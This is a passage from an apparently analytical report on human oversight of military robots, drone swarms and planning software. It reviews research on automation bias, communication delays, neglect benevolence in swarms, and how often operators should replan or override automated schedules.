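Several language-model agents working together are even harder to follow. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* includes a scenario called "Three cooks, one broth", in which each agent optimises its own part of a problem and produces a valid answer. In the platoon, one agent might choose the fastest route for the trucks while another sends the drones to the place with the best view. If the drones can't see the trucks from there, the lieutenant will find the problem only by comparing the two plans.

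Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues were also done in laboratories. A tired lieutenant working in the rain will probably read less of the screen than a student in a laboratory.

### Too much trust and too little

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Too much trust leads to automation bias, in which a person follows wrong advice (an error of commission) or fails to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People who trust too little reject good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*.

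In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied reliance on AI among 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese participants all lived in cities. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or enemy, with part of the image hidden. After five practice rounds, they did ten more. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer.

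The advice came from a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some participants read that this teammate had been extensively tested and trained, and others read that it was still being tested. In fact, Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot are more discerning. Confidence in one's own skill also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for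 those who got every round right.

The upper end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since half-trained observers should often accept help. Accuracy provides some better evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

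Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill in practice, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

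This is encouraging for the Army, but the cause is unclear. The cadets had more training and knew more about AI, but they also took the survey three years later than the public did. They responded more to the description of the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested. That would be sensible in a real unit, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice.

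Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the number of rounds they counted is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a cadet's correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer did not reject the advice.

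The experiment did not test errors of omission, which may matter more to a leader on the loop. The cadets got advice in every round except the control rounds and only had to judge it, whereas the sergeant has to notice that the mine-detection software has not flagged a suspicious patch of ground. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People have good reason to trust a machine that has long worked well, but they get less practice in catching its mistakes.

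### How a poor picture causes opposite mistakes

A leader who cannot tell what a machine is doing will sometimes fail to step in when it needs help, and sometimes step in when it doesn't. Suppose the trucks stop 20 times during an operation, and the lieutenant's screen shows the same motionless icon each time. In 12 cases, the truck is waiting for a drone to check the ground and will continue by itself. In the other eight, its software has frozen.

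If she always has the sergeant drive the truck on by hand, she makes 12 unneeded interventions, some of which may put a truck on a mine. If she always waits, she misses eight faults. She could compromise by waiting two minutes. If half of the drone checks are over by then, she makes six unneeded interventions and reaches all eight frozen trucks two minutes late. If she waited longer, she would make fewer unneeded interventions but reach the frozen trucks later.

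If the screen also shows the reason for each stop, and that reason is right 90% of the time, she can expect about one unneeded intervention and one missed fault when she follows it. Showing the reason reduces both kinds of mistake, whereas telling her to be bolder or more patient would have reduced one and increased the other.

The sergeant's trust in the trucks follows the same pattern. After he has driven a truck onto ground it was right to avoid, he may leave the next one alone too long. If that one turns out to have been frozen, he may go back to stepping in early. Each time he is reacting to the last mistake because the screen gives him no better information, and this makes him look inconsistent.

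### When the link is slow or gone

When the link is slow, the lieutenant sees old video and her orders arrive late. If video from the truck takes two seconds to reach her, she takes 1.5 seconds to react, and her order to brake takes two seconds to get back, a truck moving at five metres a second travels 27.5 metres before it starts to brake. She may also order a turn, see no response, and order another, and the truck then carries out both.

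The display can help by showing how old its information is and estimating where the truck is now. Researchers have also tried this with robot swarms whose communications are delayed. The estimate is good while the truck keeps to its route, but it is worst just after the truck has swerved around something, when she most wants to know where it is.

If the enemy jams the link completely, an icon frozen at the last known position can look like a hovering drone. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within 900 metres of that position after one minute and within nine kilometres after ten, an area 100 times as large.

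The lieutenant can estimate the drone's position much better if she knows its orders. If it must fly home by a set route after one minute without a signal, she can work out roughly where it should be and when it should arrive. She can also use its battery life to work out the latest time it can still be in the air. A soldier near the route may be able to see or hear it. But she cannot know what the drone has found or whether it has left its route to avoid something. She also cannot tell from silence alone whether it is behind a hill or has been shot down, although the second becomes more likely once it is overdue.

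When the link to a weapon breaks, the effect depends on the human's position in the loop. A turret that needs approval for each shot stops firing, which leaves the trucks exposed to drones. A turret that fires unless somebody intervenes can no longer be stopped, though its designers may have made it cease fire when it loses the signal. The lieutenant has to know which will happen before she sends soldiers near it.

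The return of the link is also risky, because orders sent during the gap may arrive late. Suppose the sergeant told the drone at 0410 to follow a car leaving the village, and the order gets through at 0420. If the drone obeys at once, it abandons the village to look for a car that left ten minutes ago. The drone should first report its position and current task, and act on an old order only after the sergeant confirms it.

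## Intervening too early: why a group of robots may need to be left alone

An order that reaches a drone ten minutes late can send it after a car that has already gone. When robots in a group steer by watching each other, an order can also do harm by arriving too soon, even if it is correct and the radio link is perfect.

This problem arises in swarms whose members follow simple rules about their neighbours. The operator usually cannot command one robot in such a swarm, so he gives a single order to the group and waits while the robots adjust to one another. The platoon's trucks don't have this problem, because each drives its own route.

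### How robots settle on a heading

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulated swarm of 40 wheeled robots. The operator broadcasts a compass heading, but no robot can measure exactly which way it is facing, so each one interprets the order with a random error, which is more than 45 degrees about half the time. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and those of its neighbours within four metres.

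In an invented example, three robots in a row receive an order to drive north. B, in the middle, can see both others, while A and C can see only B. The table shows how many degrees each robot's heading is to the right of north, with negative numbers for left.

| Seconds after the order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | −15 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 8.3 | 20 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 14.2 |

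The difference between A and C halves each time, from 90 degrees to 11 in six seconds. The robots eventually agree on a heading about nine degrees off north, because averaging removes their disagreement but not all of their error.

If the operator now orders them east, each robot misreads that order too, and the group returns to a state like the one in the first row. An operator who gives a new heading every few seconds will never see the group move together.

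The group can also split. Walker and colleagues' robots drove at half a metre per second, so two robots with headings 90 degrees apart can separate by 0.7 metres every second. Once they are more than four metres apart, they no longer see each other. If no chain of other robots connects them, they stop averaging their headings and the swarm splits into two groups moving in different directions.

To prevent this, operators could give a second command, which drew robots towards neighbours more than three metres away and pushed them away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres. But when a robot moves sideways to correct its spacing, it looks to its neighbours as if it has changed its heading. If an operator gives this command too early, the group may become compact but travel in the wrong direction.

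A swarm can also lose its shape when only a few robots receive the order directly. *Cohesive Networks using Delayed Self Reinforcement* (2020) explains that robots near the source of the new information respond before distant ones, so the group stretches during the change even if every robot eventually reaches the goal.

How long this takes depends on the swarm's design. Sycara compared two methods. In the first, robots recognise a leader and pass on its order. In the second, they average the leader's heading with everyone else's. In one illustration, the first method took 20 steps and the second 4,000. Robots that pass on the order also follow the operator's intent more accurately, while those that average cope better with errors. The sergeant would need to know which method his swarm uses, because a wait long enough for the first could be far too short for the second.

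### What neglect benevolence means

Walker and colleagues introduced the term *neglect benevolence* to describe how some swarms do better when a new order comes late. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the concept.

The definition of neglect benevolence uses the rules by which the system moves, including its automatic controllers; a measure of performance, such as the time to reach a goal; one human input; and the new goal. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the input in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system has neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

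Suppose performance is the time taken. Let *T*(*x*) be the time the group needs to reach the new goal from state *x* once it has the order. If the leader waits for a time *t*, the old order carries the group to a state *x*(*t*), and the total time is:

*t* + *T*(*x*(*t*))

The group's present state, *x*(0), is neglect benevolent if some wait makes this total smaller than *T*(*x*(0)).

The mission has changed, and the group will not settle at the new goal without an order. The leader therefore has to intervene, and the mistake would be to do so too early.

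### A case with one dimension

In a hypothetical example, a group of robots starts at position 0 and moves towards a point 10 metres away, slowing as it gets closer, so that its position after *t* minutes is 10 − 10*e*<sup>−*t*</sup> metres. Just after it sets off, the leader decides that she wants it within 0.1 metres of the 5-metre point instead. If she gives the order at once, the group approaches the new point in the same gradual way. The remaining distance has to shrink from 5 metres to 0.1, a factor of 50, which takes ln 50 ≈ 3.91 minutes.

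If she lets the group continue towards 10, it reaches 4.9 metres after only 0.67 minutes. She then orders it to 5, and it is already close enough. Other timings give these results:

| Order given after (minutes) | Position at that moment (metres) | Total time to the new goal (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.91 |
| 0.5 | 3.93 | 2.87 |
| 0.67 | 4.90 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 6.32 | 3.58 |
| 1.5 | 7.77 | 4.82 |

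Any wait of up to 1.1 minutes is better than no wait, but most of the benefit depends on precise timing. If she gives the order six seconds late, the total time rises from 0.67 to about 2.1 minutes. If the group has to be in place within two minutes, she has to give the order between about 37 and 46 seconds, so an immediate order will fail. Sycara likewise reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the input.

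If the new goal is instead at −5, behind the group, the total time with an immediate order is again 3.91 minutes. If the leader waits 0.67 minutes, the group is 9.9 metres from the goal instead of 5, and the total time rises to 5.27 minutes. Delay helps only when the group's current path leads towards the new goal.

Waiting helps in this case partly because the robots slow down as they near their goal. Robots heading for 10 pass 5 at a good speed, but robots heading for 5 approach it slowly. If they moved at a constant speed, they would reach 5 at the same moment whether the leader ordered them there at once or only as they arrived. She should therefore find out how her robots approach a goal before she makes a habit of waiting.

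The calculation covers only time. If there are mines between the group and the 5-metre point, she should stop the group at once, however much time the old path would save.

### The proof and the best moment

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems. Sycara describes the result as covering all stable linear time-invariant systems. These systems, which include the constructed case, settle down, respond in proportion to their inputs, and follow rules that don't change over time.

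The result is limited because a system counts as neglect benevolent if it has just one neglect benevolent state. In the constructed case, with the old goal at 10 and the new one at 5, every position below 4.9 metres is neglect benevolent and every position above 5.1 is not. The proof does not show how often a leader's robots will be in a neglect benevolent state. It also does not directly cover Walker and colleagues' swarm, where the robots' neighbours change as they move. The argument that early orders split such a swarm is based on simulations.

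Nagavalli and colleagues also devised an algorithm that calculates the best moment for an input, so that software could advise the operator. It solves the table's one-dimensional problem for a system with many robots. But it needs an accurate model of the robots, their present state and the new goal, and when the enemy is jamming the link, the leader may have only the goal. Nagavalli and colleagues doubted that people could find the best moment unaided. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) later found, in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, that people can learn to approximate it.

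The difficulty grows when the leader has several orders to give. In a doctoral thesis proposal, Nagavalli points out that a swarm's movement depends on both the order and the timing of its inputs. A leader who learns that the mission has changed must therefore choose both when to instruct the swarm and which combination of behaviours to use. The proposal includes an algorithm for choosing the behaviours when the switching times are already known.

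Sycara demonstrated the effect with robots changing from one formation to another. In one run the new order came after 10.0 seconds, which was too early, and in another it came at the calculated best time, 20.6 seconds. She also illustrated a more serious failure: an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them reached it when the operator delayed the order. These demonstrations show that the effect can occur, but not how much waiting would help a leader on an ordinary mission.

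Thome (2014), a summer student supervised by Sycara's group, reproduced the effect outside simulation with TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots. The robots formed a square and then a line. He reports a successful demonstration in his poster but gives no measurements.

### The 2012 experiment

Walker and colleagues tested their idea on 21 people. Each guided the 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could drive past targets without finding them.

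Each participant completed three missions, in random order and on different maps. One mission had no delay. In another, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to return, so participants saw the effect of an order only after 20 seconds. The remaining mission had the same delay, but with a display that predicted where each robot would be by extending its current course.

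| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The connectivity measure is zero when the swarm has split and generally rises as robots gain links to each other. With a delay, people gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues concluded that the delay had made people wait, which gave the robots time to settle.

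The explanation is plausible, but people found fewer targets with the delay than without it. The delay discouraged frequent orders, which may have helped, but it also gave people an outdated picture, which must have hurt. The predictive display corrected much of the picture, and people still gave few orders. With the display, they found on average one target fewer than without any delay, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

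Commanding less seems to have done little harm, which is useful for a sergeant with other work to do. The experiment does not show that commanding less improved the search. A direct test would remove the delay and require some randomly chosen operators to wait between orders.

Walker's later dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017), overstates the evidence. It claims that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. The 2012 paper reports that swarms were less cohesive when commands were frequent, but it does not compare how many targets frequent and infrequent commanders found. Operators found the most targets in the condition where they gave the most commands.

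The experiment is better evidence that leaders have to choose what they want from a swarm. Walker and colleagues divided the missions into three equal sets by how often participants followed a heading with the command to keep together. In the set where they did so least, the robots agreed on a heading after 74% of orders, but groups of six or more covered less ground. In the set where they did so most, the swarm was better connected but strayed further from the ordered heading. The number of targets found did not differ significantly. In a companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), Walker and colleagues call these two different but equally successful strategies. The sergeant would probably want the accurate heading in a narrow lane, but might prefer a group that stays together in a wide field.

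The delay made participants patient about some things, but they still often gave the command to keep together before they could see what their last heading had done.

A delay between the robots themselves can make people intervene more. *Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks with Inter-Robot Communication Delays and Experimental Verification* (2017) reports an experiment in which an operator steered some robots directly and the rest followed them. Without a delay between the robots, the operator steered smoothly and all the robots reached the target. With the delay, the followers lagged and the operator made repeated adjustments. The trial was brief, and the paper calls for a thorough study of human performance. But it suggests that a leader who sees live that robots are slow to respond may be tempted to correct them before they have had time to follow the last order.

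### How much influence to give the leader

Designers could also limit how strongly an operator's input affects the swarm. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) tested this with 36 people and 100 simulated robots modelled on honeybees. The robots leave a central hub to look for sites, return to report on them, and recruit others to inspect the good ones. When enough robots support a site, the swarm commits to it.

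Participants could place beacons on a map to draw robots there. One group could have eight beacons active at once, and another only one. A third group had one beacon and a software limiter, which capped how many robots a beacon could call from the hub until earlier ones had returned. Each person did three missions, one with accurate information about the sites, one with the best site missing from the map, and one with wrong quality ratings. The table shows in how many missions the swarm chose the best site.

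| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon with limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

When the map was accurate, operators with eight beacons did worst. In four of their 12 missions, the swarm ran out of time without choosing a site. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators could cause this by placing beacons so persistently that the robots never reached agreement. This resembles the harm done by frequent new headings, although the study varied the strength of human influence, not its timing.

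With a poor map, more beacons seemed to help, because people used them to explore and check what the map showed. The best amount of influence therefore depended on what the operator knew. Each cell had 12 missions, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, including the one between 6 and 11 with an accurate map.

The limiter had worked well with simulated operators. When a program kept calling robots to the site rated best in its initial information, whatever the robots reported, the swarm chose the best site in 52% of runs with the limiter and in 33% or 34% without it. But human participants did worst with the limiter. They sometimes needed to break a tie between two similar sites, and it left them too little influence to do so. An army that tests such a safeguard only on simulated operators could block useful orders from real ones.

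Human input helped overall. Across all conditions, people and robots together chose the best site in 60% of missions, compared with 34% for robots alone. The maps favoured people somewhat, since Ashcraft and colleagues had designed them to be hard for the swarm but with patterns that a person could recognise. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023) also treat human input as a potential benefit that needs measuring. Their paper, *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, presents a simulator for comparing search-and-rescue swarms that have human help with fully autonomous ones.

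### What recent tests leave open

Newer studies have mostly used simulations to examine other questions. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide robots on a screen around hazards. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), each participant steered one simulated robot while the others acted by themselves. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) is more relevant because it varied how strongly a virtual swarm held together while people tried to herd it into a pen, but it did not test whether people should wait between inputs. No test on a real swarm from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so either, so the military value of waiting is still largely unmeasured.

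In the meantime, a display could at least show whether the robots have settled. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system for commanding rovers that plots how closely they match the arrangement the operator asked for, partly to help the operator time the next command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests that software might estimate neglect benevolence from the time since the last intervention, how accurately the robots follow the ordered direction, and how well they stay together.

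The sergeant could use these signs to judge whether his last order has taken effect, but he could not decide from these signs alone whether to wait before giving the next one. A swarm that is still settling may be heading away from the new goal, as with the point at −5, and then the longer he waits, the farther it has to come back.

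## Intervening too often: experiments on replanning and overriding

A swarm may need time to settle after a single order, while a leader who works through planning software must decide how often to interrupt it. Suppose the sergeant's planner offers him a new schedule for his drones every half-minute. He can study each one, ignore them all, or request another whenever he dislikes what the drones are doing. In papers from 2010 to 2013, a group at MIT studied these choices with OPS-USERS, the simulation in which vehicles bid for tasks.

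### Four vehicles and a green button

Each of 31 participants directed two scout drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. Participants also identified the targets the vehicles found and approved each missile launch. Nothing could destroy the vehicles, so a bad order wasted time but didn't lose any equipment.

The planner could work out a new schedule about every 10 seconds, but the researchers offered one only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each time, a button turned green and a sound played to signal the offer. After about half an hour of training, each participant did one 10-minute session at each rate, in varying order.

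Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current schedule with the proposed one. Participants could accept the proposal, keep the current schedule, or ask the planner to fit in a task it had left out. If there was not enough time or fuel, the planner rejected the task. Participants could also press the button without waiting for a prompt and mark places on the map for the vehicles to search. The MIT papers call each visit to this screen *replanning*, even if the participant changes nothing.

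In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) reported that rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worsen the whole system's performance. Participants who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans made themselves busier and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

Some participants had reasons to distrust the planner. Clare (2010) reports in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that about 35% of participants found it frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", which may well have been true, since participants could not change the planner's formula.

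The researchers randomised the order of the prompt rates, but participants chose for themselves whether to ignore the prompts. Those who performed poorly also tended to have a negative attitude to drones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the prompt rate than about the effect of ignoring prompts. People who dislike the planner may do badly for reasons besides forcing replans.

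### The nine who worked with the planner

Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to look at the planner's schedules when it offered them. The rest ignored the prompts or responded to them only sometimes.

The nine changed about 30% of the schedules, usually only slightly. To find out whether these changes helped, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine with one person who played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 sessions. This person opened every schedule when prompted, accepted it unchanged and never added a search.

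| Measure | The nine, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no clear difference at 120 |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every prompt rate, and up to 50% more |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No difference |

The pattern makes sense because the planner tended to neglect distant ground, and a person could direct it there. People could also judge when to send vehicles back to places they had already covered, which may be why the gain in targets was larger than the gain in area. Tracking requires constantly calculating where several targets and vehicles will be, and the planner already tracked known targets 79% to 99% of the time. To neutralise a hostile target, the armed drone had to follow it until the order to fire came, and the planner could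 arrange that without help.

Cummings and colleagues used only the nine in this comparison because they had performed significantly better than the other 22. The 50% figure therefore shows what the best third of the group added, and an army that put an average soldier at the screen might gain much less. There was only one obedient operator, and each session lasted only 10 minutes. The obedient operator neither changed schedules nor added searches. The nine did both, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

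It also doesn't show which of their changes were unneeded. To find out whether a particular change was needed, someone would have to rerun the same mission without it. A simulation makes this possible, but the MIT group compared averages. Some changes may have led to missed targets while others more than made up for the loss.

### How frequent replanning does harm

Suppose a drone that flies at 15 metres a second is hovering midway between two woods, each 1,200 metres away. The sergeant sends it to the eastern wood. Thirty seconds later, a soldier reports movement in the west, so he replans and the drone turns round. After another 30 seconds it is back where it started, and he sends it east again because of a new report. If this continues, the drone never gets more than 450 metres from its starting point and searches neither wood. If he had left it alone for two minutes, it would have reached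 the eastern wood after 80 seconds and searched it for 40 seconds.

A planner that counts travel time gives some protection. After 30 seconds the eastern wood is 750 metres away and the western one 1,650, so a new schedule has to be much more valuable to justify turning back. The sergeant removes this protection if he raises the priority of the western wood every time he hears something about it.

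In the MIT simulation, vehicles searched when they had time to spare between other tasks. With the obedient operator, the area searched rose as the prompts to replan became less frequent. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because a new tracking task had to wait until the operator approved the next schedule, and the vehicle could continue searching in the meantime. Tiredness and poor judgment cannot explain the trend, because that operator made no decisions and usually responded in under half a second. However, the extra searching came partly from delaying other work, so it would not be an improvement for a leader who needs the tracking done at once.

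Replanning also takes attention. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated from a later experiment that identifying targets, approving launches and answering messages took about 30% of an operator's time at the start of a mission. If each replan takes 15 seconds (an invented figure), the operator would be busy 42.5% of the time when replanning every two minutes, 63% when replanning every 45 seconds, and 80% when replanning every 30 seconds, which is above the 70% threshold. In the 31-person experiment, participants had a single display, so opening the schedule screen also hid the map. At 15 seconds per replan, someone who replanned every 30 seconds would have been unable to see the vehicles half the time.

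Finally, a change that looks sensible for one vehicle can spoil a plan that covers all of them. Suppose the sergeant sees drone 2 circling over a field and sends it to look at a barn. The planner had kept it there to take over from drone 1, which is watching the lane and has to land in four minutes. When drone 1 lands, nobody is watching the lane, so he moves drone 3 there from the ford, which leaves the ford uncovered. Each correction looks reasonable to him but creates the need for another. OPS-USERS limited this problem by leaving the choice of vehicle to the planner, though an added task could still displace another because there were only four vehicles.

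The MIT papers did not count how often vehicles turned back or how often one correction led to another, so these two mechanisms are plausible but unmeasured explanations. The evidence about attention is mixed. In the 31-person experiment, more frequent prompts raised workload across the whole group. But the nine operators who worked with the planner were busy only 44% of the time on average, and this did not differ significantly between prompt rates. They still searched less ground and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120, and overload is unlikely to explain that drop. The drop is also uncertain, because the statistical test across all three rates and both kinds of operator found no significant effect of rate.

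### Letting operators set the rate

If people differ in how often they want to replan, one remedy is to let them choose. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 operators a dial that set the time between prompts to replan, from one second to six minutes, or turned the prompts off. Each operator did three 15-minute missions, which started with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

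Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but its starting setting influenced where they left it. The median setting, averaged over the mission, was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120. Operators were most likely to change it when it started at 120, usually to get prompts sooner. In the earlier experiment, people also generally could not wait two minutes between replans, and Clare and colleagues suggest they were bored. The sergeant, too, may press the button during a quiet stretch because he has nothing else to do.

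The dial seems to have helped operators manage their effort. With fixed prompts, a faster rate had made people busier. With the dial, the time operators spent busy and their own ratings of workload did not differ between the three starting points, but their performance did. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. Clare and colleagues concluded that the dial did not improve performance overall.

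The number of replans cannot easily explain why operators did worse when the dial started at 30 seconds, so this result does not prove that intervening every 30 seconds is too often. The average time between actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting points, and operators looked at schedules about equally often whether the dial started at 30 seconds or 120. The prompts themselves may have been the problem, since a flashing button interrupts even someone who decides not to press it. Differences between the missions may also explain the result. Each took place in a different scenario, and although the researchers considered the scenarios about equally difficult, they do not say whether each starting rate was always paired with the same one.

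Maere, Clare and Cummings describe an experiment with the same design in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. With more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well, so whether more replanning was better depended on the mission. The lieutenant might accept worse tracking if the armed drone is the only thing protecting her trucks, but not if her job is to tell the battalion where the enemy is.

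### Clare's model of trust and overload

Clare's 2013 thesis turned these findings into a computer model of an operator and a planner. The model includes the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an old idea from psychology that performance improves as a person gets busier, up to a point, and then declines.

Clare modelled the rise and the fall separately. An operator who trusts the planner less adds more search tasks, which help the vehicles cover new ground. Extra work hardly reduces the value of this help until the operator is busy about 70% of the time. Beyond that the value drops steeply, and an operator who is busy all the time contributes nothing.

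In the model, an overloaded operator gives less useful guidance, so the vehicles do worse. The operator sees this, trusts the planner less and intervenes more, which takes up still more time. Operators in this position think the planner is failing and have no obvious reason to suspect that their interventions are part of the cause.

To set the numbers, Clare used 60 missions from the experiment in which 30 people could change the planner's priorities. The simulation divides the map into 4,150 cells. The rate at which vehicles reach new ground is a search speed *s*, in cells per second, multiplied by the share of cells that nobody has searched yet. With a constant speed, the share of the map searched after *t* seconds is:

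1 − *e*<sup>−*st*/4150</sup>

Clare ran one mission with an obedient operator to find the planner's own search speed, and then found the speed that best matched each group of missions:

| Missions | Search tasks added per two minutes | Search speed (cells per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient operator | 0 | 2.9 |
| 26 missions that covered the least area | 2.38 | 2.4 |
| All 60 missions | 2.90 | 3.6 |
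| 11 missions that covered the most area | 4.42 | 4.9 |

Over a 20-minute mission, the formula gives about 57% of the map for the obedient operator, who accepts everything, compared with 50% for the weakest group and 76% for the best.

These operators interfered less than the best ones did, although the result looks like evidence of harmful interference. In the best missions, operators replanned more often, added more searches and spent less time studying each schedule, without being significantly busier. They were also less satisfied with the planner, which Clare treats as a sign of lower trust. These results would contradict the lieutenant if she told her sergeant only that good operators intervene less.

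The obedient operator added no searches and still did better than the weakest group. Clare's model would predict the reverse, because it assumes that adding few searches makes the operator a burden. The weakest operators may have done badly because they were slow, leaving new tasks waiting while they studied a schedule, or because they sent vehicles to the wrong places. Chance also played some part, since Clare grouped the operators by their results and the obedient operator's figure comes from one mission.

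Covering more area also does not necessarily make a mission better. When Clare grouped the same missions by targets found, the operators' behaviour did not differ significantly between the best and worst missions. The sergeant wants to find the enemy team, so this result matters more to him than the one about area.

Another experiment in the thesis supports the idea that people can intervene too little. Clare found that people who often played computer games tended to trust the planner too much. Among them, those he encouraged to trust it less achieved 10% better system performance than those he encouraged to trust it more.

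### Does performance follow an inverted U?

An invented example illustrates the idea behind the curve. The sergeant corrects the worst mistake in a schedule first, then the next worst, and so on. The corrections gain him 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, but each also loses him 2 points through the attention it takes and the work it disrupts. His running total is 6, 9, 10, 9 and 7. He should stop after three corrections, although the fourth would still improve the schedule a little.

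The MIT experiments give fair support to the rising side of the curve, but only for searching. The nine found more targets than the obedient operator, and in Clare's data the missions with the most added searches covered the most ground. The nine did no better than the obedient operator at tracking or neutralising targets.

Support for the falling side of the curve comes mostly from the 30-second prompts, which produced worse results than slower prompts in both the 31-person experiment and the one with the dial. In the first, the performance of the nine people who worked with the planner levelled off between 45 and 120 seconds, with no visible peak. In the second, only the number of hostile targets destroyed peaked at 45 seconds, and operators had replanned about equally often from all three starting points. Clare's missions barely tested the falling side, because operators were busy on average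 about 60% of the time at the start and 30% by the end, below the 70% limit that Clare took from earlier research.

The experiments also differ in what they count as intervention. One varied prompts, another recorded visits to the schedule screen, and Clare's model counts added searches. A visit to the screen that changes nothing takes attention but does not turn a drone round, while a new search may do both. Combining results for these different actions into one curve would be a mistake. The choice of outcome measure raises a similar problem, because Maere and colleagues found that more replanning improved one measure and worsened another.

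The inverted U is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but these data do not establish it or locate its peak. They don't justify a rule such as "replan every 45 seconds", because 45 seconds was one of only three intervals the researchers tried, with one planner and four vehicles.

A proper test would randomly assign people to make a fixed number of changes per mission, say none, two, five, ten or twenty, and score every mission the same way. It would also have to separate changes the operator wanted to make from those made only to fill the quota. Otherwise the groups with high quotas would do badly simply because people had run out of good ideas.

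### When the planner is better

All of this evidence comes from a planner built around 2010. A better planner would leave fewer mistakes to correct, so the best number of interventions should be lower, even for an equally skilled person.

Suppose the sergeant notices and fixes 70% of bad schedules but spoils 10% of good ones. With a planner that produces 30 bad schedules in every 100, he fixes 21 and spoils 7, for a net gain of 14 good schedules. With a planner that produces only 5 bad ones, he fixes 3.5 and spoils 9.5, for a net loss of 6. If fixing a bad schedule helps as much as spoiling a good one hurts, he does more harm than good when fewer than one schedule in eight is bad.

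He will probably not notice that he has passed this point, because he remembers the schedules he rescued and thinks the ones he spoiled needed changing. Whether his interventions help overall also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the rare bad schedule sends a truck onto a mine, he may still be right to check every one.

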